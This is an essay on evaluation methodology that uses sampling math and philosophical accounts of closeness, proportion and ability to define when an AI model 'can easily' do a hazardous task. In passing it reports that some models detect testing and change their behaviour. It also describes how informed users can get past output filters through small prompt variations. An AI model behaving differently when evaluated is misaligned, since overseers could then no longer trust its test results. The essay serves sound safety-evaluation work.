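# How to define and measure whether an AI model can easily perform a hazardous task

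## What are we asking when we ask whether a model can easily do something dangerous?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a weapon. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests, often before a model's release, and developers use the results to decide what safeguards the model needs. The results are usually reported as what a model "can" or "cannot" do. These words are harder to interpret than they seem because language models generate text partly by chance, so the same model may get a request right once and wrong the next time.

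*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued for this kind of testing when very few existing tests addressed large-scale harm. It started from the premise that a developer can unintentionally train a dangerous skill into a model. It listed nine such capabilities, including cyber-offence, manipulation, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (escaping its environment and running elsewhere). It also offered a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it does not behave as its developer intended. That rule depends almost entirely on what counts as having a capability, but most entries in the list say only that the model "can" do something, not how often or with how much help. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of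 Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) reported that the field had no agreed definition of "capability". *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a call for comments from NIST, the US standards agency, still described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a large set of numbers, its weights, that turn a piece of text into a score for every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A sampling routine converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random in line with them, adds it to the text and starts again. The usual conversion gives a token with score z_i the probability

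p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out.

In a simplified example, a model is asked "What is 47 + 38?" and the possible answers "85", "75" and "86" are single tokens with scores of 4, 2 and 1, while all other tokens score too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, the right answer has a probability of about 84%. At 2 it drops to 63%, and at 0.5 it rises to 98%, though the model's weights are the same in all three cases. Someone who asks once at temperature 1 has about a one in nine chance of getting "75". On a longer task, the model samples many thousands of tokens this way, and an early one can change the rest of the run.

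The example already contains the four things that a claim about success must specify. The task is the problem, which here is to add two numbers. The set-up is everything around the weights that stays fixed for the run. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gives a reasonable list of what this includes: the means of access to the model, the temperature, any tools, the limits on tokens or queries, and the hardware. An attempt is one run of the model on the task in that set-up. The success condition is the rule that scores the attempt, and it needs some thought even for addition. A rule that accepts only the bare numeral "85" will fail "The answer is 85" and make the model seem worse at arithmetic than it is. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as "an observation rather than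 a diagnosis" for this sort of reason, since the cause may be an unlucky draw, an ambiguous question or a fault in the program that reads the answer.

### Why bare possibility is useless

The exponential in the formula is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every finite text. (Some sampling routines cut off the least likely tokens, which makes certain texts strictly impossible, but then possibility turns on a setting that a user may be able to change.)

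Philosophers of machine learning have a thought experiment about a machine named UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random, with equal probability for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM answers our sum correctly about once in 50,000 attempts. Its chance of producing one particular text of 100 tokens is about 1 in 10^470. It therefore has some chance of producing every text that any model has ever written, including the hazardous ones. If any nonzero chance were enough to say that a model "can" do something, UNIFORM would be as dangerous as any system in existence, and no test could rule out a hazardous ability in any model.

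So the probability has to be large enough. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for a model's probability of succeeding at a task within a computing budget. Below a tiny bound ε, success counts as statistically impossible. At or above a higher bound δ, the task counts as reliably solvable, which excludes what the paper calls "lucky guesses". UNIFORM falls below ε for anything longer than a few words. The paper sets aside the wide range between ε and δ to study the two ends. A safety evaluator cannot do that, because a hazardous task that a model manages once in a hundred attempts may well fall in that range.

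### One success and a general ability

A model can answer 47 + 38 correctly without having the general ability to add two-digit numbers, which should hold across all 8,100 ordered pairs of them. Anwar and colleagues suggest a notation that makes this difference explicit: f|_A ≈ g, or "model f has capability g over domain A". Here g is the function that gives true sums and A is the set of two-digit pairs, so the claim covers two-digit sums and leaves three-digit sums open. Anwar and colleagues also distinguish between capabilities that are absent, partly present and robustly present, which is more informative than a yes or no.

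An average score doesn't show which problems a model can solve reliably. A model that scores 90% on two-digit addition may get each sum right nine times in ten, or it may always get nine tenths of the sums right and never the rest. Asking again helps only in the first case. Intuitions about people are a poor guide to which case applies. A person who can count to 100 can generally count to 83, but Anwar and colleagues mention that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, counted less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100.

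### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues also distinguished whether a model is able to cause extreme harm from whether it has the propensity to, two questions that people conflate in ordinary talk. A model that could write a convincing fraudulent letter but refuses whenever anyone asks has the ability without the propensity.

Capabilities and tendencies also differ mathematically. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from educational testing for capabilities, in which the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)). θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the probability changes, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The probability is one half when ability equals difficulty, and more ability never lowers it. With tendencies, too much can be as harmful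 as too little. For example, either too much or too little risk aversion can lead to a bad decision. The paper therefore gives each item a range of suitable values, and the probability of success falls on either side of that range. In one of its examples, a red pot holds 100 dollars and a blue pot holds 101. A model with a slight preference for red picks the wrong pot, but this mistake doesn't show that it can't compare two numbers. In experiments on six families of models, the researchers pushed the models' tendencies in both directions and found that ability and tendency together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

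With hazardous tasks the confusion usually runs one way. A refusal counts as a failure under most success conditions, yet it is weak evidence of inability. Anwar and colleagues point out that safety training often works by suppressing a capability, so a model that still has it can score badly. (Whether failures should count at all when the model's output was not directed at the task is the business of the conditional account.)

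A score for what a model can do also doesn't measure what it tends to do. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks on about twenty models, found that a composite of two knowledge tests had a correlation of +0.60 with success at tasks and −0.44 with misaligned behaviour. Twenty models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but a score that rises with one outcome and falls with the other is not measuring both. A model's tendencies may also change when it is tested. Shevlane and colleagues raised this in 2023 as a possibility for future models. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international expert assessment, reports that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

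### What counts as "the model"

A claim that model M can do X must also specify what counts as M. Under the narrowest definition, M is the weights alone, and the prompt, the sampling routine and the tools are part of the set-up. A wider definition includes what the developer ships, such as standing instructions, a search tool, and filters that block certain requests or answers. The choice of definition can change whether the claim is true. Weights that often get ten-digit sums wrong become reliable when a scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and take many steps) sends the sum to a calculator. If an output filter deletes every number, the product cannot add at all, although the weights inside it still can.

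Prompts make it harder to tell which abilities belong to the model. A model that could only add may begin to multiply if a prompt explains at length, with worked examples, how to multiply by repeated addition. It is unclear whether such a prompt draws out an ability the model already had or gives it a new one. Anwar and colleagues treat this as an open problem, along with how to divide credit between a model and its tools. They suggest borrowing from game theory, which has rules for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Evaluators can also underestimate the abilities a model already has. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance.

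Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without such additions, which seems right because different decisions require testing different systems. Whether to open a chatbot to the public depends on what the model can do with its filters in place. How strongly to guard the weights depends on what the model can do without them, because someone who stole the weights could run the model unfiltered. Some decisions also require testing the model together with a person. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they have. They recommend testing people without the model, the model without people, and the two together, to show where a success came from.

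### Proxy tasks

Evaluators cannot responsibly have a model help build a weapon to find out whether it can, so they use safer proxy tasks that seem to require the same skills. Shevlane and colleagues describe a proxy for manipulation in which the model has to get an unsuspecting conversation partner to say a particular word. Success is easy to identify, but it does not establish whether the model could also talk someone into acting against their own interests.

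*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes it meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. A multiple-choice test of addition with four options is unsound, because someone who guesses will get about a quarter of the items right. A test that accepts only the numeral "85" is incomplete, because it rejects "eighty-five". An unsound proxy for a hazardous task produces false alarms, and an incomplete one produces false reassurance.

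What a proxy test shows depends on how the proxy relates to the real task. If the proxy is a necessary part of the task, such as background knowledge that nobody could do the rest without, failing a well-run test is good evidence that the model cannot do the whole task, but passing shows only that one obstacle is gone. If the proxy is at least as demanding as the real task in every way that matters, a pass is alarming and a failure proves little. Many proxies fit neither description neatly. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) uses the term "proxy substitution" for a benchmark that measures success on its own task instead of the capability it was meant to measure. It proposes that evaluators first write down the capability claim, then check that the test can distinguish the capability from behaviour that merely resembles it.

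Vaccaro and colleagues go further and propose measuring the gap between a proxy task and the hazardous one. Researchers would describe tasks along a common set of dimensions, compute how similar any two are, and trust a proxy only after it had predicted performance on other tasks within a stated range of similarity. Their example threshold, an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, is low, since a proxy could meet it and still leave almost three quarters of the variation in performance unexplained. The checks would also have to use tasks that are safe to run, so applying their results to the hazardous task would still be an extrapolation.

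### Six readings of "easily"

Even with the task, the set-up, the success condition and the boundary of the model all fixed, "easily" can mean several things:

- Success is close by: the model succeeds in at least one situation sufficiently similar to the actual one, for instance after a small change to the prompt.
- Success is frequent across cases: the model succeeds in a large enough share of the relevant situations.
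- Success is reliable when tried: the model nearly always succeeds when its output is directed at the task.
- Success is likely per attempt: a single run has a high probability of success.
- Success is likely within k attempts: at least one run out of k will probably succeed, which matters most to someone with a checker, that is, a way to tell which run it was.
- Success is cheap to obtain: it takes little money, time, skill or computation.

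A model might complete a hazardous task once in 200 attempts, at five cents an attempt, with refusals making up nearly all of its failures. It is then unlikely to succeed on any single attempt, but success may be close to certain when it doesn't refuse. If the attempts are independent, it will very probably succeed at least once in a thousand. A person who could check each result instantly and for free would spend an average of ten dollars to get a success, but would spend far more if it took weeks of laboratory work to find out which attempt had succeeded. An evaluator could report the same record as "cannot easily" or "can easily" without misstating a number. Company policies now tie extra safeguards to capability thresholds, so the choice between these readings can determine whether a safeguard applies.

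## What does it mean to say that something could easily happen?

Philosophers analyse claims about what could happen using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way for things to be, and the actual world is one of them. Philosophers call a world closer the more it resembles the actual one, so a world that differs only in how one coin landed is much closer than a world where there has never been life on Earth. Something could happen if it happens in at least one possible world. The two main accounts of "could easily happen" differ on what "easily" adds to this. On the closeness account, something could easily happen if it happens in even one world that is close enough to the actual one. On the proportion account, it has to happen in a large enough share of the relevant cases.

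### The closeness account

After a drawn football match, a supporter might say that her team could easily have won, because the other side would not have scored if the goalkeeper had stood two inches further to the right. But if her team could have won only by starting to train much earlier and recruiting better players, she would have to admit that it couldn't easily have won. In *Modality and Explanatory Reasoning*, Kment (2014) uses examples like this to argue that possibility comes in degrees. How easily something could have happened depends on how much the closest possible world in which it happens differs from the actual one.

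*Two Notions Of Safety* (Dutant, 2010) counts a possible world as close if its distance from the actual world is within some cut-off. On this account, p could easily happen if and only if p is true in at least one close world, and otherwise we are safe from p. To measure distance, Dutant adopts the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's suggestion that p is close at a given time if a slight variation in the initial conditions would have led to p. This leaves open which variations are slight and how far back the initial conditions lie. Dutant's guidance on both is only rough. The variations should respect ordinary regularities and the stable properties of the objects involved, and they should usually start not long before the event. He pictures the possibilities as a tree, on which an alternative is closer the later it branches off from the actual course of events.

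On this picture, the alternatives closest to a language model's actual output are those in which the sampling routine drew a different token, because everything before the draw stays the same. Alternatives with a reworded prompt diverge a little earlier, and those with a different training run diverge months earlier. An evaluator who counted alternatives that distant could say that nearly any model could easily have had nearly any ability. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do with the existing model.

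### Unlikely but easy

Things that could easily happen are usually fairly likely, but winning a lottery is an exception. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has almost 14 million possible results, so any one ticket is almost certain to lose. But it would win if just a few balls fell differently. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard concludes that the risk of an event depends on how little would have to change for it to happen, not on how probable it is.

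*Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) examines two cases that Pritchard uses to support this. In both, a bomb in a populated area has a one in 14 million chance of exploding. One bomb explodes if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. The other explodes if three things all happen: the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard considers the lottery bomb clearly riskier because far less about the world would have to change for it to explode.

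Ebert and colleagues presented the cases to 105 people. The respondents tended to prefer the bomb with the horse, the football team and the Queen, as Pritchard would expect, but most of them judged the two risks to be equal. They may also have preferred that bomb because a lottery result is easier to imagine, or because they didn't believe the odds that Pritchard assigns to that bomb. A bookmaker quoted the researchers 5,000 to 1 on a similar football result. Three independent events at those odds would happen together about once in 125 billion times.

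An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine gives a more realistic example, the climber Alex Honnold, who climbed El Capitan without ropes. His skill and preparation made a fall unlikely, but the slightest misstep would have killed him. The essay concludes that he took a great risk because he could easily have died, even though he was unlikely to. Even here, the climb may seem so risky partly because the outcome would have been so bad.

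Closeness also follows a different logic from probability. If neither P nor Q could easily happen, then "P or Q" couldn't easily happen either, because any world where "P or Q" is true is one where P happens or Q happens. Ebert and colleagues call this checklist reasoning, and note that some regulators rely on something like it when they dismiss small risks one at a time. Probabilities, however, can add up. The chance of rolling a five is one in six, as is the chance of rolling a six, but the chance of rolling either is one in three. *A unified theory of risk* (Hirvelä and Paterson, 2024) objects to the closeness account because it permits checklist reasoning even though risks can add up.

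Small probabilities do add up in the case of AI models. Suppose a model could complete a hazardous task in a thousand independent ways, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 63%, so a safety argument that dismissed each one as too unlikely to matter would be badly wrong.

### If every chance is close

The lottery suggests that an outcome with any chance of happening, however small, can be close. In *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio show the consequences with the example of a dropped marble, which on some interpretations of quantum mechanics has a tiny chance of passing straight through the floor. If every outcome with a nonzero chance is true in some close world, the marble could easily pass through, and nobody knows that it will land on the floor. We would then know almost nothing about the future,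 since almost everything we believe about it has some chance of being false.

The same principle implies that language models do not differ in how easily they could write a correct and hazardous text. Even UNIFORM, the random-token machine, could easily write one. The vast number of other texts it might write instead makes no difference, just as, on this account, the number of tickets in a lottery makes no difference to how easily any one of them could win.

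A weaker principle, that a high chance but not a low one guarantees that an outcome happens in some close world, also leads to trouble. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio find this principle very natural, since it's hard to deny that a washing machine with a high chance of breaking down could easily break down. But suppose that a model has a one in a million chance of completing a task on each attempt, and that its users make five million independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is over 99%, so some particular attempt succeeds in a close world. That attempt could therefore easily have succeeded, even though its chance of success was only one in a million. The other attempts are no different, so there is no good reason to treat them differently. Whether a single attempt could easily succeed then seems to depend on how many other people are using the model.

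Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio discuss three ways to avoid the problem. The first is to give up the link between high chance and closeness, which means denying the point about the washing machine. The second is to measure closeness separately for each subject, or even each belief, so a world that is close for one marble's owner may not be close for the owner of another. For an AI model, this would mean specifying whether a claim concerns one attempt or everything that happens to the model once it is on the market, which is good practice in any case. The third is to consider what happens in most close worlds instead of all of them. They object that two claims can each hold in most close worlds even if they don't hold together in most of them. That is a serious problem for a theory of knowledge, because people should be able to combine what they know. It matters much less for a theory of risk,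 because the total risk can be large even when each part of it is small.

### Asbestos in the wall

Ebert and colleagues argue against the closeness account with the case of someone who is about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia and wonders how great the risk is that it contains asbestos. No world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself, so if the wall does contain asbestos, the risk on this account is as high as it can be. The risk can be low only if the wall is free of asbestos, so the person has to know what is in the wall before she can say how risky it is to drill.

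Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, accepts this conclusion and argues that it is less strange than it sounds. If someone shoots me, I was not safe from being shot, however unlikely the shooting was. He also imagines a man who lives above buried nuclear waste that will kill him. The man is clearly at high risk of dying from radiation, and it would be odd to add that the risk of there being waste under his garden is low, when the waste is what endangers him. Grossi thinks the conclusion seems absurd because people confuse this kind of risk with probability, or with what it is reasonable to believe on the evidence. He considers both closeness and probability legitimate notions of risk.

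His reply is convincing about John, but it doesn't help the person with the drill, who needs an estimate she can make before she knows the answer. An evaluator who tests a model before release is in the same position. The closeness account also fails to distinguish some risks once the answer is known. Hirvelä and Paterson imagine throwing a six-sided die and a twelve-sided one, where a player loses a large sum on each die that lands on 1. If both land on 1, the account makes the two throws equally risky, although the six-sided die was twice as likely to land that way. Similarly, it would treat two models that had each completed a hazardous task once as equally risky, even if one succeeds in half of its attempts and the other succeeded through luck that will never recur.

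Ebert and colleagues prefer an account based on what is normal, which they want to use alongside probability. An event is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation, as when a car fails to start. Abnormal events do happen, so the fact that an event happened does not make its risk maximal. But any result of a fair lottery is as normal as any other, so this account also gives a one in 14 million result the highest possible risk. It therefore doesn't help an evaluator distinguish a rare success from a common one.

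### What could happen here and what normally could

Dutant uses normality for a different purpose, to separate two things people may mean by "close". In one of his examples, Sharon sees a rock that looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one behind the rock, where it always hides because the rock is shaped like a sheep. Sharon could not easily have been wrong in these circumstances. Yet most people feel she was right only by luck, since normally there might well be no sheep behind such a rock. Other philosophers have described cases in which a hidden angel or demon steps in whenever someone is about to form a false belief. Error is then far away in the actual circumstances, but it is close if we consider normal variants of them, which have no angel or demon.

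An output filter can have the same effect as the angel. Suppose a model would write a hazardous text in one attempt out of five, and a filter catches the text every time. In the actual circumstances no user could easily get it, but normally, without the filter, many could. Dutant compares the two standards using a cocktail party where you drink from one of the few safe glasses on a tray, and most of the others contain a hallucinogenic drug. Hallucinations aren't a normal result of going to a party, but driving home would be wrong, because you could so easily have taken another glass. Dutant concludes that what could happen in the actual circumstances is the better guide to action, and that judgements about what is normal are probably a quick substitute for it. By this reasoning, a filter that stops every attempt makes the product safer, and a decision about the product should take that into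 account, but only if slight variations would not get past the filter. If a small change to the request is enough, users could easily get the hazardous text in the actual circumstances too.

One of Dutant's tentative rules for what counts as normal would also handle UNIFORM. Under this rule, a world with only 100 tosses of a fair coin has no normal variant in which all 100 land heads, but a world with 2^100 tosses has normal variants that contain a run of 100 heads. A coherent page from UNIFORM is a similar run of luck, so it would not be normally close unless the machine had produced an astronomical amount of text. But the rule depends on what is highly likely, so it repairs closeness by reintroducing probability.

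### From worlds to set-ups

An evaluator can avoid some of these difficulties by ranking set-ups instead of complete worlds. Ordinary use then replaces the actual world, and the evaluator asks how far a set-up has to depart from ordinary use before the model succeeds. A set-up fixes only the conditions for attempts, whereas a complete world also includes the outcome of every attempt. Ordinary use can therefore be at distance zero without settling whether the model succeeds there, so the asbestos objection no longer applies.

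The evaluator now has to say how often the model must succeed in a set-up for that set-up to count. If d(s) is the distance of set-up s from ordinary use, p_s is the success rate in s and τ is the lowest success rate that counts, the model's distance from success is

D = min { d(s) : p_s ≥ τ }

Suppose a model completes a task in 0.1% of attempts when asked in the ordinary way. Its success rate rises to 2% after one change to the wording, 30% when the prompt also includes worked examples, and 60% when the model also has a suitable tool. If each change counts as one step, success is one step away when the threshold τ is 1% and three steps away when τ is 50%. If any chance above zero is enough, both this model and UNIFORM are already zero steps from success. With τ at 1%, UNIFORM doesn't qualify after any number of steps, because no rewording can raise its success rate.

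D also depends on how the evaluator measures distance, which is harder to settle than τ. Kment observes that a measure of closeness has to give different weights to different kinds of similarity, and that people use different standards in different contexts. Counting the words that differ from an ordinary prompt is simple, but it would rank a three-word change that took a specialist months to find as smaller than pasting in a long document, which takes a few seconds. Measuring effort, in money, time and skill, would reverse that order.

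### The proportion account

The proportion account comes from work on dispositions, which are properties such as fragility that concern what a thing would do. On a simple analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped. But a fragile glass may land on a cushion, so some philosophers replaced "dropped" with an exact description of the fall, such as from one metre, on Earth, onto a surface of a stated hardness. *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) argues that no single condition is adequate, however exact.

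Vetter (2012), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, sets out Manley and Wasserman's argument before amending it. They imagine a very sturdy block of concrete with one weak spot, which breaks only if it lands on a particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force, setting off a chain reaction. Nobody would call the block fragile, even if that case happened to be the one in the exact description. They also imagine a crystal glass that is fragile even though there is one particular way it could fall without breaking. An object therefore doesn't have to break in every case to be fragile, but breaking in one case is not enough. On Manley and Wasserman's formula, an object N is disposed to do M in condition C exactly when N would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where a C-case is a specific way for the condition to hold. This also explains how one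 thing can be more fragile than another, since it may break in a larger share of cases.

Vetter's objection concerns the word "would". On the standard theory, an object would break in a given case only if it breaks in all the closest worlds where that case obtains. She imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every case. It is then not true in any case that the object would break, so the formula gives it a proportion of zero, even though it is obviously fragile. Her solution is to make the cases so specific that each contains only one world, centred on the object at a particular time. The object either breaks or survives in each of these, so it breaks in about 99% of them and counts as fragile.

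A language model that samples its output is much like Vetter's object. Suppose it succeeds in 99% of attempts in every set-up. The original formula counts only set-ups in which the model never fails, so it would treat this model the same as one that never succeeds. Vetter's version counts each attempt as a separate case, so the model scores 99%.

Her other complaint is that the formula gives no figure for the suitable proportion. A typical fragile thing might break in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it. In Manley and Wasserman's example, a man disposed to become violent in the evening does so on about a third of evenings. If fragility means being disposed to break in any situation at all, the proportion may be under 1%, because a glass spends nearly all its time in a cupboard or in careful hands. A threshold therefore means nothing until someone specifies which cases to include.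 For an AI model, a 1% success rate at a hazardous task would be enormous if measured over everything users ask for, since hardly any of those requests involve the task. The same rate over requests for that task could be quite low.

### Which set-ups count, and for how much

To turn the proportion account into a number, an evaluator needs a list of set-ups, the success rate p_s in each, and a share w_s that says how much each set-up counts. The shares add up to 1, and the score is the average

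A = Σ_s w_s p_s

If every set-up gets the same share, the result depends on how the evaluator drew up the list. A model that always succeeds in 10 set-ups out of 100 and never in the other 90 scores 10%. If the evaluator adds 900 trivial rewordings of prompts that fail, and they fail too, the score falls to 1%, although the model hasn't changed. An evaluator who wanted a reassuring result could get one by padding the list in this way.

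Each prompt's share of the score should depend on the decision the test is meant to inform. Suppose that a model succeeds in 90% of attempts with ten prompts written by experts and in 2% of attempts with ninety ordinary prompts. If every prompt has an equal share, the model scores 10.8%. If the shares instead reflect actual use, and only one request in a thousand resembles the experts' prompts, the score is about 2.1%. This is the right figure for estimating how often ordinary users will come across a success. For someone who has the experts' prompts, the score is 90%. All three scores describe the same model and the same attempts, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the shares used to calculate it.

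Hirvelä and Paterson propose a way to combine closeness with proportion, in which every world counts but closer worlds count for more. In their example, five worlds are given similarities of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 to the actual world. Dividing each similarity by their sum, 3, gives shares of about 33%, 23%, 23%, 17% and 3%. The risk of an event is the sum of the shares of the worlds in which it happens. An event that happens in only two of the five worlds has a risk of 20% if they are the two most distant worlds, and about 47% if they are the two with a similarity of 0.7.

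If the worlds are set-ups, the same arithmetic gives a score that counts success in near-ordinary use heavily and success in exotic set-ups lightly. Grossi objects that any account which favours the actual world makes a bet on one number of a die slightly riskier just because that number came up. Like the asbestos objection, and for the same reason, this has little force against a ranking of set-ups. But near-duplicates can still distort the score, and the similarity figures need their own justification. The method is a reasonable choice for accidents and casual misuse, which mostly start from ordinary use, but a poor one for determined misuse, where people look for exotic set-ups.

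### Models P and Q

An average over set-ups, like an average over sums, can hide how the successes are spread. For example, across 100 equally weighted set-ups, model P might always succeed in 10 and never in the other 90, while model Q succeeds in 10% of attempts in every set-up. Both average 10%. The table shows which of them counts as able to do the task easily under each of three possible rules.

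| Rule | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| The average success rate is at least 10% | Yes | Yes |
| At least half of attempts succeed in at least 5% of set-ups | Yes | No |
| At least 5% of attempts succeed in at least half of set-ups | No | Yes |

The last two rules each have two thresholds, one for the share of set-ups and one for the success rate within a set-up. Manley and Wasserman considered a similar account for chancy objects, replacing "would" with "would probably". Vetter objected that such an account needs two thresholds where hers needs one, and said that anyone who wanted the more complicated account had to justify it. The second threshold is worth having for language models because a user can choose a set-up and keep using it, but can't choose which token the sampling routine will draw. A user can therefore avoid P's failures by using the right set-up, but can't avoid Q's.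 Vetter puts all attempts in a single pool, so her account doesn't distinguish between the two models.

P and Q differ in how sensitive they are to the set-up. If the set-ups are a hundred wordings of one request, P is extremely sensitive to wording and Q is not sensitive at all. An evaluator who tries each wording once may miss this, because P will succeed exactly ten times and Q about ten times. A second round usually reveals the difference, because P will succeed with the same ten wordings again, while Q will succeed, on average, with only one in ten of the wordings that worked the first time.

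Statisticians express this by splitting the variance of a single attempt into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_s(1 − p_s) + variance of p_s across set-ups

Here p̄ is the overall average, so the left side is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both models. For P, all of this comes from variance across set-ups, and for Q, all of it comes from chance within them. A test report that gives only an average, with or without a margin of error, doesn't show which source of variance the evaluator found.

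Reporting a model's score on the best wording of a hazardous task can overstate what the model can do. Suppose an evaluator tries each of the hundred wordings ten times on Q, whose true success rate is 10% for every wording. The chance that at least one wording succeeds four or more times is about 72%. The evaluator should therefore test the best wording again with fresh attempts before reporting its score. P's best wordings would still succeed every time, while Q's would usually fall back towards 10%.

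### A user who knows the weak spot

Manley and Wasserman's concrete block isn't fragile, because a builder who handles it roughly will almost certainly not break it. But someone who wants to break the block and knows about its weak corner doesn't need it to break in a large share of cases, because he can bring about the case in which it does whenever he likes. Malicious users can do the same with a model, which seems to be a strong objection to judging hazardous abilities by the proportion of cases in which the model performs the task.

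Knowing the weak spot can help a great deal. Suppose that a user wants twenty successes and can recognise a success. With Q, this takes 200 attempts on average. With P, a user who tries the set-ups in random order will find one that works after about nine attempts on average and will succeed on every later attempt in that set-up, for a total of about 28. A user who already knows one of the ten needs only 20. But a user who picks a set-up at random and never changes it has a 90% chance of never succeeding with P, whereas with Q they will eventually get all twenty.

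A defender of the proportion account can reply that the relevant cases are now those of an informed user. Such a user never enters the 90 set-ups in which P fails, so those should have a share of zero. P then scores 100% and Q still scores 10%. I think this reply works, within limits, because the formula does not specify which cases are relevant, and it is natural to choose different ones for a careless builder and a saboteur.

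The reply makes the verdict depend on what people know, which can change while the model stays the same. If someone publishes one of P's ten set-ups, a task that was difficult for most users may become easy for all of them within a day. A safe likewise becomes less secure when its combination leaks. A claim that users can't easily get a model to do something should therefore include a date and an assumption about what those users know.

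Evaluators may also not know which set-ups let a model succeed. If only one set-up in a thousand works, an evaluator who tries 100 at random has about a 90% chance of finding none that work. Random sampling is a fair test of what an uninformed user would encounter. To estimate what an informed user could do, the evaluator has to search deliberately for set-ups that work, as such a user would.

The definition also has to limit what the informed user knows. Otherwise, a user who already has the solution could paste it into the prompt, and every model that can copy text would pass. The user's knowledge should be limited to what a real user could plausibly obtain, and it should not make up most of the solution.

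## Does a failure count if the model was not trying?

Suppose one model refuses a hazardous request 99 times out of 100 and succeeds once. A second model tries the task all 100 times and also succeeds once. Both have a success rate of 1%, so they score the same on the proportion account. But the first model succeeded the only time it tried, and anyone who found a way to stop the refusals might have a very capable assistant. The conditional account counts only the times a model tries, so it separates the two.

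### Ability as success when one tries

On the traditional conditional account of ability, which philosophers often trace to David Hume, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This account explains some cases that the closeness account gets wrong. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe might open it with a lucky guess, so on the closeness account she could easily open it. But we wouldn't normally say she is able to, and on the conditional account she isn't, because she would almost certainly fail if she tried.

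A good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt, even though she is able to make putts like that one, so "would do it" in the account has to mean "would usually do it". People who cannot try are a more serious problem for the account. In a well-known example, Sam has such a strong phobia of red sweets that he can't even try to take one. Nothing is wrong with his arm, so he would succeed if he tried. The account therefore implies that Sam can take a red sweet, but he can't. By the early 1970s, many philosophers thought cases like this had refuted the simple account.

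Under a later amendment, a person can do something if some action is open to her now and trying that action would usually result in her doing the thing. No action open to Sam would end with a red sweet in his hand, so the amended account correctly implies that he can't take one.

### A version for language models

Philosophers of machine learning have adapted the account to models. On their version, a model can do a task if there is at least one set-up in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is directed at the task. An output is directed at a task if that is the best explanation of why the model produced it. This avoids the question of whether a model has intentions, and "trying" is only shorthand for producing output of this kind. (An attempt is still any run of the model, whether or not the model tries.)

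An evaluator can test such an explanation by making small changes to the prompt. The prompt contains a query, the problem to solve, such as the pair of numbers 47 and 38. If the model is adding, changing the query should change the answer, but rewording the rest of the prompt should not. The table shows how four kinds of behaviour fare on this test.

| Behaviour | 47 + 38 | 48 + 38 | "The sum of 47 and 38" | Trying to add? |
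|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds correctly | 85 | 86 | 85 | Yes |
| Adds but forgets to carry the ten | 75 | 76 | 75 | Yes |
| Follows an instruction to answer 85 to everything | 85 | 85 | 85 | No |
| Follows an instruction to pick a random number from 80 to 90 | 85 | 82 | 88 | No |

The model that forgets to carry is trying and failing, so its errors count against it. The last two behaviours give the right answer to the original question by coincidence, so those answers are not evidence that the model can add.

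Sampling complicates the test because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The model that answered "85" with a probability of 84% at temperature 1 would give different answers in about 27% of pairs of runs on the same prompt. An evaluator therefore has to compare how often each answer appears before and after a change, rather than compare single outputs. In translation, there may be no irrelevant change to make, since almost any change to a passage changes its correct translation. When the task is to write a report of several pages, even a trivial rewording of the prompt will change the output, so the evaluator has to decide which differences matter. If two abilities always produce the same behaviour, no behavioural test can distinguish them, and the evaluator would have to examine the model's internal computations.

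With a test for trying in hand, the evaluator follows five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many queries for it.
2. Choose several set-ups, and carry out steps 3 and 4 in each.
3. Run the model on every query.
4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, to each output, and discard the outputs that fail it.
5. Conclude that the model can do the task if, in at least one set-up, it reliably succeeds on the queries that remain. If there is no such set-up, conclude that it can't.

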